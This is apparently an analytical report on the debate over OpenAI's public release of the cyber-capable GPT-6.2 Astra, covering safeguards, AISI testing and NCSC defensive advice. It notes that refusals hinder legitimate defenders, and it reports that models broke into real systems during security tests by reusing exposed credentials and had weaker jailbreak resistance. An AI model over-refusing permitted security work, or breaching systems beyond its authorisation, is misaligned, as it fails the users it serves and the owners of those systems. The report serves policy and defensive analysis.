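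PYMNTS's advice to banks is sensible as a planning assumption, mainly because attackers can use models from developers other than OpenAI, including open-weight ones that nobody monitors. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, as saying it is "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors will lag the best models by many months. The agency noted that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the vulnerability discoveries made with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This doesn't show that the cheap models are equally good, because a vulnerability is easier to find when researchers already know it exists. But a bank that waits for better evidence may lose its customers' data, whereas preparing too early only means spending some money sooner than necessary.

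In September, two months before GPT-6.2 came out, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, had expressed concern about AI and cyberattacks. The concern was therefore a response to the general trend and not a judgement on this model.

### The case for wide release

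OpenAI's main argument is that defenders everywhere should have frontier models before attackers can use offensive AI widely. In August, it wrote that attackers would increasingly use AI at great speed and scale, sometimes with no human involved, and that "defenders have a narrowing window to prepare". OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists "Democratizing cyber defense" as the first of five pillars.

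Defenders complain that refusals get in their way. Axios reported in August that the companies want to equip defenders without accidentally giving malicious hackers the same abilities. OpenAI removed most of the refusals for its own researchers, who then used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. They also found three critical flaws in a popular database and a serious flaw in Chrome's code engine, which Google has fixed.

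These results support Daybreak more than a general release, because they came from a model that only vetted users could access. OpenAI's August argument was also about "trusted defenders". Someone could accept that argument and still think OpenAI should have limited GPT-6.2 to Daybreak.

There are two further reasons to sell the model to everybody. First, vetting misses many of the people who fix software. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may never apply to Daybreak, but can use the default model to find a flaw and write a patch. Second, most customers don't buy GPT-6.2 for security work. In November, PYMNTS also reported OpenAI's claims that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at a sixth of the cost, and leads on financial work such as valuation workbooks. Withholding the model would deny it to a bank's analysts because of an ability they never use. Blocking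 only the dangerous requests would take much less away from legitimate users, provided that it works.

Supporters of release can also point out that other developers offer cyber capabilities too. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind scheme offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, and that Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that the company's public models might block. If other developers are close behind, a delay by OpenAI would protect people for only a few months.

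A few months could be valuable, though, if defenders used them to fix their systems, which is an argument for giving defenders access first. OpenAI did not do that with GPT-6.2. The public could use the default version from 17 November, but two weeks later there was still no known announcement of either model in Daybreak. The restrictions on the public version reduce the harm from releasing it first, but they also mean that defenders got no head start with the new model on the tasks it normally refuses.

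### The case against

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports his conclusion that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. Defenders at a bank, for example, have to test an agent's repairs to the payment system first because breaking it would be a disaster, whereas a thief may not care if his agent breaks it.

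Chismon was writing about AI in general, not opposing the release of GPT-6.2. His argument can even support giving defenders less restricted models, since restrictions cause some of their disadvantage. But defenders with a better model would still need to test changes to live systems, so wide release wouldn't by itself eliminate that disadvantage.

The evidence from the summer was more encouraging than his argument suggests. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, according to Martin, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. But most of this evidence comes from before OpenAI had released any model with a Critical rating. Some attacks also take months to come to light, and patches protect only the people who install them.

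Critics of wide release also worry that the safeguards could fail. OpenAI partly answers this in *Path to Astra*, saying that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the safeguards work when they are switched on, but they were mostly off in July. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI has acknowledged weaker jailbreak resistance and says it tightened refusals to compensate, but no outside test of the finished cyber safeguards is known.

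Safeguards that focus on exploits could also miss simpler attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin notes that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

Another objection is that OpenAI rates the models it sells and has a growing commercial interest in security. Shao says the company sees security as an important path to more business customers. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion this year, about twice last year's figure. The objection is fairly weak against the Critical rating, because AISI tested Astra and agreed with the rating. It is much stronger against OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are good enough for a public release. AISI's network test measured only what the model can do without safeguards, so outsiders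 mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own assessment of whether they are sufficient.

When Mowshowitz wrote that he did not expect OpenAI's precautions to be enough "if it mattered most", he was discussing monitoring and alignment checks for AI self-improvement, not the cyber safeguards.

The most practical objection is that people fix flaws more slowly than models find them. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it. If maintainers could fix five flaws a day, the 588 previously unknown Linux flaws would take them about four months. OpenAI's supporters can reasonably reply that the flaws were there anyway, and that it is better for a defender to find them first. However, a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that is slow to install it can be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

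On balance, the release is easier to defend than PYMNTS's account suggests, because OpenAI blocks much of the most dangerous help and the model has many other uses. But this defence depends heavily on how well the blocks work in GPT-6.2, and that is the point on which there is the least public evidence.

### What the NCSC advises

On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, the British government told organisations to prepare for more capable attackers. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The advice is based on a test run with safeguards off, so it isn't evidence that the public version of GPT-6.2 gives attackers the same capability.

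KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out the recommendations in order of priority:

- **Systems connected to the internet.** Organisations should take systems offline if they don't need to be online, and put many of the others behind a corporate VPN or identity checks. They should patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
- **Old systems.** If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove it. Until then, it should assume that an attacker may already be inside.
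- **Everything else.** Organisations should use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, keep tested backups, practise responding to incidents, and remove unsupported software.

The bank can't take its statements server offline, because customers need it, but it can patch the server quickly, watch it for suspicious activity, and make sure that staff can isolate and restore it. The bank also has an old administration page that only employees use, which it could move behind the VPN this week. Patching helps only with reported flaws, while moving the page also protects against zero-days, because attackers can't exploit a page they can't reach.

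GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours. If a bank took five days to install a patch, an attacker would have time for about seven such runs in a row. The comparison is rough, because those runs attacked a whole simulated network that nobody was monitoring, but it shows why the NCSC now measures a good response in hours. Patching that fast is risky because updates sometimes break things and a bank would normally test them for longer, so it makes sense to start with the systems that outsiders can reach.

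AISI's result gives less support for putting the internet connection first, because a set-up error let the models start partly inside the network. It better supports the advice on monitoring and isolation, which still help once an attacker is in. The order is still reasonable, because the bank doesn't have to catch attackers it has kept out.

The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protections, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework. It said such attacks would probably be detectable, which helps only if someone is monitoring the network and can respond in time.

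The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. KBY Technologies, citing AISI, puts these models four to six months behind the best ones. If that gap holds, they would match GPT-6 Astra between January and March, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May. These dates could be too early if open-weight models don't keep up with the latest jumps in cyber ability. Once they do catch up, the restrictions on GPT-6.2 may matter much less to an attacker. The NCSC already considers risk assessments from 2025 probably out of date.

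### Did a government review GPT-6.2 before launch?

The UK government's AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. Its network test ended on 13 November, according to Constantin, four days before OpenAI launched the model. AISI published the results on 1 December, so customers used the model for two weeks before they could read them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI needed AISI's approval to launch. AISI's network test did not include GPT-6.2 Sol.

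There is no known public record of a US government review of either model before launch. An agency may have tested them confidentially, but neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have published any findings or conditions. OpenAI's action plan makes a general promise to coordinate with government, and the company says it consulted federal and state security experts when writing the plan, but neither shows that anyone in the US government examined GPT-6.2.
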